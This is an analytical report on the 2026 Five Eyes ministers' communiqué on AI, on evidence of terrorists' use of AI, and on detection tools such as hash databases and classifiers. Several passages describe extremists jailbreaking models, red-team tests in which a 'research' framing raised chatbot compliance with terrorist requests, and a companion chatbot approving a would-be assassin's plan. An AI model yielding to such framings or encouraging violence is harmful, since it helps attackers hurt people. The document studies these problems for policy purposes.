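# The Five Eyes Security Ministers' 2026 Sydney Meeting on AI, Terrorism and Organised Crime

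## The Sydney meeting and what the ministers agreed

The Five Country Ministerial is a yearly meeting of the home affairs and public security ministers of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Australia chaired the 2026 meeting, held in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. The ministers then issued a communiqué, a joint statement of their political intentions. *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026) has sections on hostile states, terrorism, security at major events, organised crime, and artificial intelligence.

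AI comes up in four of the five sections, mostly as something that makes existing threats worse. The ministers' clearest promise on AI is to work with industry on "timely access to frontier models", meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. They also discussed which models governments might need to examine more closely, but announced no decision.

### The ministers' meeting and the Five Eyes

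The five countries share intelligence through a partnership called the Five Eyes. Public Safety Canada's *International Forums* dates the alliance to the years after the Second World War. It grew out of wartime contacts between British and American code-breakers, and its main work is still intercepting communications. The name comes from a marking that restricted secret documents to officials of the five countries.

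The Five Country Ministerial is much younger and deals with policy: what laws to propose, what to ask of technology companies, and how to align border and policing practice. It first met in Monterey, California, in July 2013, and immigration ministers joined in 2016. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which supports that country's minister at the talks, says the forum is "not part of the core Five Eyes intelligence-sharing arrangement". Its working groups cover aviation security, critical infrastructure, cyber security policy, research and development, and the control of people and goods at the border. The attorneys-general of the five countries have a separate forum, the Quintet, which has often met alongside the ministers.

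The ministers themselves blur the line between the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and their own meeting. Tony Burke, Australia's Minister for Home Affairs and the host in Sydney, told reporters that he and his guests formed "the most formidable intelligence sharing security partnership in the world". That is a fair description of the alliance but a poor one of the meeting he had just chaired. The communiqué's statements about AI are evidence of what five interior ministries want from industry and from each other, but only weak evidence of what the five countries' signals intelligence agencies are doing with AI.

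Those agencies have their own channels, and two of these had already taken up AI that June. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) summarises a joint warning from the five countries' cyber security agencies. They said that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation, so an organisation's assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years". They advised business leaders to strengthen basic security practices and reduce exposure. The police work through the Five Eyes Law Enforcement Group, which scheduled a London meeting for 16 to 18 June that would include technology companies. According to the Australian Federal Police and Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission's *Five Eyes Law Enforcement Group target serious online harms* (2026), the heads of the two Australian agencies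 went there to promote technology partnerships and AI tools.

Agreements in the ministers' communiqués can lead to commitments from companies. The forum's best-known product is a set of Voluntary Principles to Counter Online Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse, a code of practice for technology companies that followed the 2019 meeting and that the five countries launched in March 2020. According to Public Safety Canada's *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué* (2023), 19 companies had made commitments under it by June 2023, though that number doesn't show how much abuse the principles have prevented. The forum has also issued joint statements on ransomware and, with Japan and India, on end-to-end encryption.

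### Two terms: frontier model and classifier

The ministers did not define "frontier model" in the communiqué. In ordinary use, it means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Unlike software built for a single task, a general-purpose model can write code, summarise a case file and look for weaknesses in a network. Older models drop out of the frontier category as newer, more capable ones are released.

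Legislators need a more precise definition, and they have chosen different ones. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares "dual-use foundation models", a term from a 2023 US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, with the European Union's "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The two terms overlap but are not synonyms. *What Are Frontier AI Models*, from the US think tank Third Way, finds that laws most often use a threshold of training compute, the number of computing operations used to make the model. Compute is easier to measure than capability, but it is only a proxy for it. Five governments that promise each other "timely access to frontier models" without defining the term may therefore have somewhat different models in mind.

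A classifier is a program that assigns an item, such as a post, a payment or a face, to a category, usually by giving it a score and comparing the score with a threshold. Suppose a bank's classifier scores transfers from 0 to 1 for likely fraud, and the bank holds everything above 0.9. If the bank lowers the threshold to 0.8, it will catch more frauds but also hold more honest payments, which are called false positives.

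Much of the police work that Burke described to reporters involves picking a few items out of a great many. This is what classifiers do, although the word "classifier" does not appear in the communiqué, and much of the work needs no frontier model. The everyday AI that police and border forces might use is therefore largely a different technology from the frontier models that the ministers promised to pursue access to.

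### Who came and what Burke told reporters

Burke hosted Markwayne Mullin, the US Secretary of Homeland Security; Shabana Mahmood, the British Home Secretary; Gary Anandasangaree, Canada's Minister of Public Safety; and Mark Mitchell, New Zealand's police minister, who attended as Associate Minister for National Security and Intelligence. Mitchell gave the agenda two days before the communiqué, in the New Zealand National Party's *Five Country Ministers meet on security challenges* (2026). He listed AI first, followed by terrorism and violent extremism, scam centres, the illicit drug trade and state threats, whereas the communiqué leaves AI until last.

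Burke spoke to the press on 26 August, and the *Transcript* (2026) his office published is the fullest public account of the talks by a participant. He made two separate points.

Burke argued that terrorism, organised crime, foreign interference and espionage, which governments used to treat as separate problems, have become linked in the last few years. He called this a "convergence" and gave the example of the attack on the Adass Israel Synagogue in Melbourne, which he said was "masterminded through Iran, using organised crime". The attack was an act of terror to the congregation, the work of a foreign state to counter-intelligence officers, and a job for hired criminals to detectives. If those investigating terrorism, foreign interference and organised crime each keep their own files, none of them has the whole case. This is a sensible argument for agencies to share what they know, and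 the ministers took the same line in the communiqué, where they describe states' growing use of "proxies".

AI plays no part in the example, though. Burke linked convergence to AI by saying that the ministers were meeting just as AI promised a rapid acceleration. He supported this with a single figure, on how quickly attackers now exploit software flaws. He then said that anything enemies can use as a weapon is also a tool for governments, and that the ministers had held "extensive conversations" about using AI against terrorism, drug smuggling, scams and scam centres, and organised crime.

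Burke disclosed almost nothing else. He told reporters that the nature of security conversations would always limit what he could say, and he named no system, company, trial or sum of money. Reporters asked eleven questions, none of them about AI. Six concerned migration, including several about visas for British backpackers. Four were about a royal commission on antisemitism, and one was about the killing of the Australian aid worker Zomi Frankcom.

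Press reports made the talks sound more focused on AI than the record supports. Deccan Chronicle's *Five Eyes Nations Discuss AI To Combat Terrorism, Organised Crime*, a news agency story from the same day, attributes to Burke the claim that AI's capacity to cause harm had "dominated" the talks. The transcript does not contain that word, or anything as strong. AI may have taken up most of the two days, as the agenda suggests, but the claim rests on a reporter's paraphrase, and the communiqué, which lists AI fifth of five, lends it little support.

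Burke said that his first ministerial was the online meeting of 2024 and that all his counterparts have changed since then. He was therefore the only one of the five ministers who agreed the Sydney text to have been party to the forum's 2024 undertakings on AI. There has been less turnover since 2025. Mahmood, for example, was already Home Secretary when the ministers met in London that September.

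### The communiqué, section by section

In the section on state threats, the ministers accuse hostile governments of growing "brazenness and sophistication". They list cyberattacks, the harassment of exiles and diaspora communities, the targeting of critical infrastructure, and threats to economic security through harmful investment and supply chains. They name no country, although Burke publicly named Iran on the second day of the meeting. They say advanced technology, "including artificial intelligence", is amplifying these threats, and propose a "whole-of-society approach" that involves civil society, technology providers, the media and universities.

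On terrorism, the ministers single out young people who radicalise online and attackers with mixed ideologies. They write that they have agreed "a range of actions", but describe only joint assessment of emerging threats and practical collaboration on them. In two sentences on AI, they say it gives terrorists new tools for radicalisation, propaganda, attack planning, fundraising and projecting threats, and gives governments an opportunity to counter them "like never before".

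In the section on major events, the ministers look back to the 2026 World Cup and ahead to the 2028 and 2032 Olympic Games, and they promise to work more closely on counter-drone capabilities, counter-intelligence and counterfeit goods. The section doesn't mention AI.

Organised crime gets more space than any other subject, and most of it concerns scam centres and synthetic drugs. Scam centres are sites where criminal groups run large-scale online fraud, often with trafficked workers. The ministers commit to working with host countries, sharing information and deepening partnerships with industry. They say the scam threat is "largely driven by artificial intelligence-enabled technology" and by a more dispersed network of criminal enterprises. They also promise coordinated action against producers and shippers of drugs, tighter control of the precursor chemicals used to make synthetic drugs,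 and support for transit regions such as the Pacific, but they do not mention AI in the passage on drugs.

The next section, on AI and national security, is three paragraphs long. The conclusion then reaffirms older commitments on borders, irregular migration and online harms. It includes an aim to explore how "new technologies" can help the police make the internet safer for children, and a commitment on lawful access, which means obtaining private data under legal authority such as a warrant.

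Burke's main message at the press conference was that the five countries want to use AI against criminals and terrorists. Oddly, the communiqué gives this idea only one sentence in the section on terrorism and, if "new technologies" means AI, half a sentence in the conclusion. The ministers present scammers' use of AI as a cause of the problem, but do not suggest that AI might help to catch them. Burke also said the ministers had discussed using AI against drug smuggling, but the communiqué does not mention this.

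### What is promised, what was only discussed, and what is merely stated

A communiqué of this kind mixes promises, minutes and opinions, often within one paragraph. The table sorts every passage on AI by its verb.

| Section | What the ministers wrote about AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| State threats | Advanced technology, including AI, amplifies hostile states' activity | Asserted |
| Terrorism | AI gives terrorists new tools for five purposes, from radicalisation to fundraising | Asserted |
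| Terrorism | The same tools offer a new opportunity to counter terrorism | Asserted |
| Major events | Nothing | – |
| Organised crime | AI-enabled technology and dispersed criminal networks largely drive the scam threat | Asserted |
| AI | Shape AI's opportunities for prosperity and public services, and counter its security risks | Committed, in general terms |
| AI | Deepen collaboration with industry, including by "enabling timely access to frontier models" | Committed |
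| AI | Work together on the safe, secure and responsible application of AI | Committed, in general terms |
| AI | The implications of AI models, and characteristics that "may require additional government scrutiny" | Discussed |
| AI | Lessons from each country's AI tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an invented emergency | Shared |
| Conclusion | Explore how new technologies can help police make online spaces safer (AI not named) | Stated aim |

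The ministers made three commitments, but two of them are too general to test. A government that neglected the "safe, secure and responsible application" of AI would not admit it, and outsiders could not prove it.

Access to frontier models is the exception, since a country either has it or does not. Even so, the sentence omits most of what a reader would need to check it. The ministers do not specify who would get access, which could be government agencies, the companies that run power grids and banks, or both. They also do not define "timely", which could mean before a model's public release, on the day, or soon enough afterwards to patch the flaws that the model can find. The stated purposes, to "support secure innovation and strengthen cyber security", fit any of these readings.

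The passage on scrutiny is deliberately weaker still, using "discussed" rather than "agreed". Ministers negotiate these texts, as Public Safety Canada explains, and negotiators choose between those words with care. The most likely explanation is that the five governments had no common position to announce, though they may have had one and preferred to keep it quiet. In either case, the text does not support the claim that the Five Eyes countries have agreed criteria for dangerous AI models. On tabletop exercises, the ministers report that their countries compared notes on those each had already held, but they do not commit to holding a joint one.

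The ministers give no figures or sources for their assertions. Most are cautious enough to accept anyway. For example, the claim that AI gives terrorists "new tools" would be true if only a handful of them had used it. The claim about scams is much bolder, because "largely driven" is a statement about causes. It is also ambiguous, because "This" could refer to the fast-growing threat, the large financial losses or the severe mental stress mentioned in the previous sentence. AI might be increasing the number of scams, the proportion that succeed or the average loss. Each would call for different evidence and probably a different remedy.

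The ministers' commitments are not legally binding. The UK government published the *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026) on 28 August as a "policy paper", and the text has no signature block, provision for ratification or procedure for disputes. Its practical force is within the five countries' bureaucracies. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial* page explains that ministers agree outcomes at each meeting and "set out directives for the group in the year ahead", which the communiqué then summarises. Officials can cite the text when they seek money or staff for a joint AI project, but citizens who think the project has stalled have no comparable use for it.

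### How the wording changed from 2023 to 2026

In *Import AI 471*, an issue of his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calls the statement notable for having three paragraphs specifically about AI (Clark, 2026). The ministers had already given AI its own section two years earlier, at the top of that year's statement.

In 2023 the ministers devoted one sentence to AI, under the heading of foreign interference, in which they agreed to keep examining the risks and opportunities of emerging technology such as generative AI.

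*Five Country Ministerial Communiqué* (2024), from New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, opens with a section called "National Security Risks of Artificial Intelligence (AI)". In it, the ministers warned of new vulnerabilities "both to and from AI systems", meaning that AI could be the target of an attack as well as the means. The uses that worried them most were disinformation, malware, terrorist content, deepfake pornography made without consent, and child sexual abuse material. They agreed to keep sharing information about how each government was managing the risks, and to make sure that their "shared values shape international standards and governance for AI". The section does not mention industry.

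The section does not appear in the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2025* (2025), the record of the London meeting a year later. That record mentions AI in three places, each time as part of another subject. The ministers wanted to use it at the border "wherever possible", noted the rise of AI-generated child abuse material, and observed that emerging technologies bring both risks and opportunities for counter-terrorism.

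The section returns in 2026 with different contents. The ministers no longer mention international standards for AI. They also do not mention disinformation, or AI-generated child abuse material, which featured in both previous texts. The 2024 text described scam centres as a cyber security problem, with no stated link to AI, and the 2025 text did not mention them. The 2026 text describes AI as one of the two things driving them.

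The new elements in 2026 are access to models, scrutiny of models and the rehearsal of emergencies. Clark's case is stronger on this point. He notes that earlier statements did mention AI, typically as something to study or as an ingredient in other crimes, and that a practical focus on access to models is very unusual. The texts of 2023, 2024 and 2025 support him, as none of them mentions getting access to a model. In 2024 the ministers worried about what people might do with AI, and by 2026 they also worried about whether their own side could get the best of it in time.

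Clark also infers that the passage reflects tension over which countries get access to the technology, and that it amounts to an admission that the intelligence services' in-house capabilities cannot match those of private developers. Both inferences are plausible, but neither is in the communiqué, where the ministers do not mention their intelligence services' own capabilities or who has been refused access. Anthropic sells frontier models, so Clark has both inside knowledge and a stake in the matter.

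### What the communiqué leaves out

The 2026 text sets no deadlines, and the only future dates in it are those of two Olympic Games. It commits no money and mentions no source of funding. The ministers name no agency, institute or working group to carry out the AI commitments, although their forum has a standing group on cyber security policy and their cyber and police agencies had both been working on AI two months earlier. They name no AI company. They provide no measure for judging whether access to frontier models is more timely in August 2027 than it was in August 2026, and they do not promise to report back.

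Some of this lack of detail is normal. Communiqués are short, five governments have to accept every word, and a public list of which agency will get which model would interest adversaries. The "directives" that ministers give their officials may well be more detailed than the public summary, which is consistent with Burke's remark about the limits on what he could disclose. The ministers may therefore have a plan even without a published deadline.

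But the ministers have made specific commitments before, of a kind that the AI section of the 2026 communiqué lacks. In 2023 they committed to a central repository of hashes, digital fingerprints that let police recognise a known image of child abuse without anyone having to look at it again. They described what the repository would do and aimed to have it in operational use in 2024. The 2024 communiqué named outside bodies that the ministers meant to work through, such as the international Counter Ransomware Initiative, and committed them to ask companies for updates on the child-safety principles.

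The hash repository also shows that setting a date achieves little on its own. The target was 2024, but the ministers did not mention the repository in their communiqués that year, in 2025 or in 2026, so readers cannot tell from the texts whether it is running or has lapsed. The ministers also promised in 2024 to shape international AI standards, but they did not report in either later communiqué what the five countries had done about it.

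## Assessing how terrorists use AI

The ministers promised to assess emerging threats together, which gives officials five misuses of AI to examine: radicalisation, propaganda, attack planning, fundraising and "projecting threats". The public evidence for the five is very uneven. Extremists clearly make a lot of propaganda with AI, and enough attackers have consulted chatbots since the start of 2025 that researchers keep counts of them. The public evidence on fundraising consists of little more than warnings.

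Most of this evidence shows that terrorists use AI, but much less of it shows what they gained from it, which governments need to know when deciding how much to spend on the problem.

### Four tests of AI's contribution

If detectives find months of chatbot conversations on a suspect's phone, an assessor can ask four questions about them, each harder to answer than the last.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Easy mistake |
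|---|---|---|
| Was AI present? | Chat logs, account records, testimony | Treating ordinary use of a chatbot as a sign of danger |
| Was it useful? | A match between the chatbot's answers and what the suspect then did | Assuming that a detailed answer was correct, or that the suspect followed it |
| Did it make a difference that a search engine would not have made? | A comparison with what the same person could have found and done without AI | Comparing AI with no help at all |
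| Did it raise the number or severity of attacks? | Trends in attacks and casualties, compared between groups that use AI more and less | Blaming AI for every death in a case where it was present |

The first mistake matters more each year as chatbot use grows. If police arrest 30 teenage plotters a year and a third of all teenagers use chatbots, about ten of the plotters will have used one. When two-thirds of teenagers use them, about 20 will have. The number of plots "involving AI" will have doubled even though the danger hasn't changed.

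On the third question, a fair comparison would look at how often people succeed and how long they take. Showing that the same facts were already online is not enough, because a chatbot can also answer follow-up questions and explain why something failed. The answer to the fourth has to allow for AI hindering attackers as well as helping them, because a would-be attacker who asks a chatbot for help leaves a record. In September 2025, two young men in Belgium tried to make explosives to attack a public figure, and their internet searches on how to do it gave them away, according to Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026). Chatbot conversations could expose plotters in the same way.

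### Propaganda

Europol, the EU's police agency, describes extremists in 2025 using image, audio and video generators to make deepfakes, memes and GIFs, and using bots to spread propaganda and recruit. Much of the AI-made material was hate speech or what Europol calls "awful but lawful" content, because developers train most AI tools not to produce illegal material. Some users got round this by jailbreaking, or wording requests to defeat a model's safeguards, and shared their methods. Europol had used stronger language a year earlier in the 2025 edition of its report, which ThreatBeat quotes as saying that the use of AI for propaganda and hate speech had reached "unprecedented levels", especially on the far right. Hardly anyone had used the technology three years before, so even modest use could have been unprecedented.

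Less than three hours after the murders at a children's dance class in Southport, England, on 29 July 2024, an X account called Europe Invasion posted an AI-generated image of knife-wielding men in traditional Muslim dress outside Parliament. According to CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, the image received around 900,000 views. Other people used AI to make a xenophobic song about the murders and an image advertising a rally in Middlesbrough.

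A skilled person with editing software could have made the same picture, but AI made it quick and easy. Speed matters most in the first hours after an attack, when facts are scarce, so propaganda arguably passes the third test. It does not pass the fourth on this evidence, because view counts do not measure violence. The example is also only loosely about terrorism, because the authorities did not classify the Southport attack as terrorism and anti-immigration accounts are not necessarily terrorist.

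### Young people, online networks and chatbots

Young people's involvement in terrorism is better documented than AI's role in it. Around a third of the 486 people whom EU countries arrested over suspected terrorism in 2025 were under 18, most of them boys (Cook, 2026, *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11*, Associated Press). Prevent, Britain's programme for people at risk of being drawn into terrorism, received referrals for 8,778 people in the year to March 2025, 27 per cent more than the year before (HSToday, *UK Terrorism Threat in Focus*). However, a referral shows only that someone was concerned, so referrals can rise faster than the risk.

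Some of these young people have no clear cause. "It's violence for the sake of violence," the EU's counter-terrorism coordinator, Bartjan Wegter, told Cook. Europol describes the Com network as a loose set of online groups whose members seek status through cruelty. One branch carries out cyberattacks, another grooms and extorts mostly underage girls, and a third commits arson, stabbings and murders. In June and July 2026, investigators from nine European countries found about 4,340 web addresses linked to the network.

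None of this depends on generative AI. Europol puts more weight on recommendation algorithms, which push extreme material towards people who have shown an interest in it, and on scores, rankings and challenges borrowed from video games.

Another concern is that a chatbot might itself radicalise someone. Jonathan Hall, then the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, made AI the theme of his report *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025). The report considers seven kinds of terrorist harm from generative AI and concludes that chatbot radicalisation is "the most difficult problem". Police cannot arrest a chatbot as they could a human recruiter, it has no intentions that a court could judge, and its conversations with users are private.

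The best-known case is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had told a companion chatbot that he was an assassin, and it had replied approvingly. In 2023 a court sentenced him to nine years. Quinn's *GenAI Could Be Weaponised by Extremists, Warns UK Watchdog* retells the case from Hall's report. The messages show that the chatbot encouraged him, but not whether he would have entered the grounds without that encouragement.

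People who work on online safety describe a similar pattern. One participant in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) spoke of chatbots that told users with violent plans to "follow your dreams" because they had been built to be supportive, not to radicalise anyone. A chatbot could plausibly encourage violence in this way without an extremist behind it. But the evidence is second-hand, and a person who confides a plan to a chatbot may have already decided to act. An assessor would want to know whether the violent ideas appeared before the first conversation or only after many of them.

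The five countries' police chiefs also targeted serious online harms at their London meeting in June. The Australian police's announcement of the meeting sets out an agenda for work with technology companies, but it is not evidence that the companies agreed to anything or that fewer children have come to harm.

### Attack planning

The evidence of misuse has changed most for attack planning. Hall's July 2025 report treated the level of the threat as "purely theoretical" without further evidence of use in practice, according to Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’*. That description is now out of date, though the evidence is stronger for some of the cases since then than for others.

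The man behind the Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas in January 2025 had used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives and on evading the police, according to investigators' logs cited by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. It also cites an analysis of a school attack in Finland in May 2025, in which a 16-year-old boy stabbed three female classmates after spending months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan. ASIS International calls both "mass casualty events", although the driver was the only person who died in Las Vegas.

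*AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) describes a deadlier case, the November 2025 explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorists online, found that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion. Police in Montreal arrested a teenager in late August 2026, around the time of the Sydney meeting, on suspicion of planning a school attack. They allege that he used AI in the suspected planning.

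ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in the Netherlands, identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. According to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention body, Tech Against Terrorism's tracker lists more than 30 public cases and links them to more than 70 deaths. The tracker also covers other regions and other kinds of mass violence, so the totals do not conflict. Neither total is a count of attacks that AI made possible, and "linked to" means only that people died in cases where the attacker had used AI.

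Plotters used AI in three ways, according to a database of plots from 2025 described in Small Wars Journal (2025). They used it to learn things, to picture an attack in advance, and to refine their tactics through back-and-forth advice. A search engine works reasonably well for learning but much worse for refining tactics, which is where AI is most likely to pass the third test.

Other researchers have tested whether chatbots give attackers useful information. Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 leading models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist uses, and 32 per cent of the requests produced "genuinely usable" information, according to DW. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* reports that presenting the request as research raised the proportion to 42 per cent. Models with their safety controls removed complied with almost every request. Anyone can download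 and alter open models in this way, so better safeguards at the large AI companies would not stop terrorists from using them.

In October the organisation published results for more than 130 models, of which three in five failed. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model fails if it scores below 90 out of 100 or gives even "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject". The summer's figure of about a third was a share of answers rather than models, so the two results are not directly comparable. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later obtained information for hypothetical attacks from four popular chatbots that had at first refused.

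These experiments show that help is available, but not that an attacker could use it or that he could not have found it elsewhere. To test whether he could have found it elsewhere, researchers would have to give some volunteers a chatbot and others only a search engine, set both groups a harmless task about as difficult as the attacker's, and compare the results.

### The four tests applied to Boko Haram

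The fullest account of a terrorist group's use of AI comes from north-east Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, whose two factions have fought the Nigerian state and each other. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports her findings.

*Presence.* The interviewees said that both factions used commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They described specialist units that managed accounts and paid subscriptions, answered commanders' questions and kept ordinary fighters away from the tools. Foreign jihadists, some linked to Islamic State, came to train selected commanders between 2023 and 2025, and one session drew around 30 to 50 people. Juelich relies on the memories of former members, and account records from the AI companies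 would be better evidence. But members of two hostile factions gave similar accounts and are unlikely to have invented them, so the evidence passes the first test.

*Usefulness.* AI use probably passes the second test. Former members said AI helped them make more powerful explosives and deploy fighters more efficiently. One recalled sending 200 fighters on an operation and losing 60, and said AI later helped the group learn that 20 were sometimes enough. These accounts are good evidence that fighters believed AI was useful, but weaker evidence that they were right, because they were enthusiasts judging their own methods.

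*A difference beyond a search engine.* Chatbots possibly helped the commanders more than a search engine would have, but this is hard to judge. Their ability to troubleshoot a particular weapon is evidence that they did. However, the foreign visitors who taught the commanders to use chatbots may also have brought military experience of their own, and an experienced jihadist could have given the same advice to attack in smaller groups. Juelich does not claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

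*Number or severity of attacks.* Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, so this remains unknown. If researchers could establish when and where the training sessions took place, they could compare trained units' attacks before and after the sessions with untrained units' attacks over the same period. A change only among the trained units would be evidence that the AI training had an effect, although researchers would still have to rule out the visitors' other lessons as the cause.

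### Fundraising and projecting threats

The latest official evidence gives little sign that terrorists use AI to raise money. Europol's 2026 account of terrorist finance does not mention AI. It covers salaries, donations, crowdfunding, theft, fraudulent charities and the sale of propaganda, with money moving through couriers, informal transfer networks, cryptocurrencies and video games. The previous edition had named financing tools among the areas where AI was opening new possibilities, according to eucrim's *Europol TE-SAT 2025*. Researchers at the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) have warned that software agents could launder money in many tiny transfers, but this is not evidence that terrorists have used them. Extremists presumably use chatbots to write appeals for money, which would be hard to tell apart from propaganda.

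The ministers did not explain what they meant by "projecting threats". They may have meant making a group look more dangerous than it is, for instance with faked footage, or helping it to strike far from home. If they meant the former, AI could matter even if it never contributed to an attack, because terrorists aim to create fear. Europol mentions deepfakes, but as a form of propaganda. The nearest example of helping a group strike far from home is the Islamic State contacts who trained Boko Haram, although they travelled to the camps in person.

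### Growing fast or overstated?

Those who think the threat is growing fast cite how quickly the evidence has changed. For three or four years, groups such as Islamic State and al-Qaeda used AI mainly for propaganda. The plots of 2025 followed, and Juelich concludes from her interviews that observers have "significantly underestimated" terrorists' adoption of AI. The training sessions are the most worrying part of her account, because skills shared between groups outlast the arrest of any one member. Defence24, a Polish defence news site, argues that Europol itself has paid AI too little attention.

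Sceptics reply that terrorists rarely need new technology. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 per cent of attacks in the last decade, and that a group loses money and reputation when an innovation fails. Lack of knowledge is also only one of the obstacles. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that groups with close ties to local people may avoid indiscriminate killing for fear of losing their support, and that groups that do want to kill indiscriminately still face material and organisational barriers. In the EU in 2025, nine of the twelve completed attacks by lone actors involved a blade, a kind of attack to which a chatbot can add little.

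The argument that terrorists are conservative about new technology applies well to expensive projects such as autonomous weapons. It is weaker for chatbots, because asking one a question costs almost nothing and puts nobody's reputation at risk. Broekaert and Clarke, who are themselves wary of alarm about Islamic State and AI, say extremists typically adopt technologies that are cheap, easy to obtain, simple to use and available off the shelf, a description that fits chatbots almost perfectly.

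Attack statistics do not settle the matter either. Attacks in the EU, including foiled and failed ones, fell from 58 in 2024 to 45 in 2025. This is weak evidence for the sceptics, because most of the fall came from left-wing and anarchist attacks, which dropped from 21 to 12 and were mostly acts against buildings and vehicles in Italy. Jihadist attacks held steady at 24, and the number completed rose from six to nine. Numbers this small can change for many reasons, and these figures do not isolate the effect of AI.

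The two sides are partly answering different questions. There is good evidence that terrorists' use of AI is growing, and fair evidence that some plotters found it helpful. Nobody has yet shown publicly that AI has increased the number of attacks or made them deadlier. Governments should still plan for that possibility, because proof would come only after people had died.

### What a joint assessment would need

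The five countries do not yet count the same crimes as terrorism. Canada listed 764 and the Maniacs Murder Cult, two groups linked to the Com network, as terrorist organisations in December 2025. Britain had listed the Maniacs Murder Cult that June. A stabbing by a follower of 764 might therefore be recorded as terrorism in one country and as ordinary crime in another. Europol keeps no statistics on this kind of violence, partly because definitions differ.

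National reviews could supply some of what is missing. In March 2026 the US congressman August Pfluger asked the GAO to review terrorists' use of AI, which he described in his letter as a technology that could "fundamentally alter the global terrorism landscape". He wanted to know how AI had changed extremists' ability to conduct terrorism, which is close to the third and fourth tests. MeriTalk reported that the GAO had accepted the request but was waiting for staff to become free. The GAO's chatbot experiment addresses a narrower question.

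In Britain, the executive summary of Hall's *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (2026) does not mention AI, though the report covers events from two years earlier. Hall planned a last annual report on the digital side of terrorism before his term ended in November. The government has since named a former judge, Rupert Jones, to succeed him (Home Office, *Reviewer of state threats and terrorism legislation appointed*, 2026).

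An outsider could recognise a serious joint assessment without seeing any secrets if the five governments published a common definition of an AI-related case, the number of cases each country had found, and how many passed each test. They would also have to report the plots in which AI misled the plotters or helped the police catch them.

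## Using AI to find terrorist content and suspects

In Sydney the ministers said they would look for "practical and proven solutions" to terrorism, according to the text the Australian Department of Home Affairs published, but they did not say which uses of AI they consider proven. Some of the possible uses are years old. Technology companies compare uploads with known terrorist material and use classifiers to detect new material. Police forces compare faces in a crowd with a list of people they want to find. The most ambitious idea, predicting who will turn violent, has the least evidence to support it.

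### Matching known content

A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so companies looking for terrorist images use perceptual hashes, which stay almost the same when someone shrinks, compresses or lightly edits a picture. Software measures how much two hashes differ and reports a match if the difference is small enough.

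The best-known database of terrorist hashes belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. When a moderator at one company decides that a video is terrorist propaganda, the company adds the video's hash to the database without sharing the video itself. Other members then compare that hash with the hashes of their own users' uploads. A company that finds a match applies its own rules, so it might delete the post, send it to a moderator or leave it up because it is part of a news report. Software can apply the first moderator's judgement thousands of times, which saves a lot of work but can also spread a mistake widely.

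The database covered 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts in 2024, according to GIFCT (2025). That figure does not measure how many copies the members caught, how many they missed or how many innocent posts they removed. In GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, a working group and START, a US research consortium on terrorism, recommended ways to make the database more accurate and transparent. GIFCT planned to adopt these recommendations during 2025.

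GIFCT also has an emergency procedure for attacks with an online element, such as a livestreamed shooting. It activated the procedure seven times in 2024 and 14 times in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). The increase may reflect more such attacks, but GIFCT revised the procedure in 2025, so the two figures may not be comparable.

A shared hash database protects only the platforms that use it. The five governments sit on GIFCT's advisory committee, and in the 2024 communiqué, published by New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, they pressed GIFCT to admit a broader range of companies and to help smaller platforms. Even with more members, the database could not detect new material, which is the method's main weakness. An extremist can use an image generator to make a new picture for every post, and none of these pictures will match a stored hash.

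### Classifying new content

For new material, platforms rely on classifiers. In the older method, people label thousands of posts as terrorist or harmless, and a model learns which words and images go with each label. The model then scores new posts, and the platform sets thresholds for acting on the scores. It might delete posts with very high scores at once, send doubtful ones to a moderator and leave the rest alone. With a large language model, the platform can skip most of the labelling and write its policy into the model's instructions, so it can change the policy within hours of an attack.

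Extremists make this harder by writing in slang that outsiders misread. *IYKYK* (2025) asked language models to define words from Stormfront, a far-right forum, and Incels.is, a forum hostile to women. It also had models look for calls to action in French posts and, separately, grade how radical the posts were. Separating these tasks is sensible because someone can hold extreme views without urging anyone to act on them, and the police have much more reason to worry about the urging.

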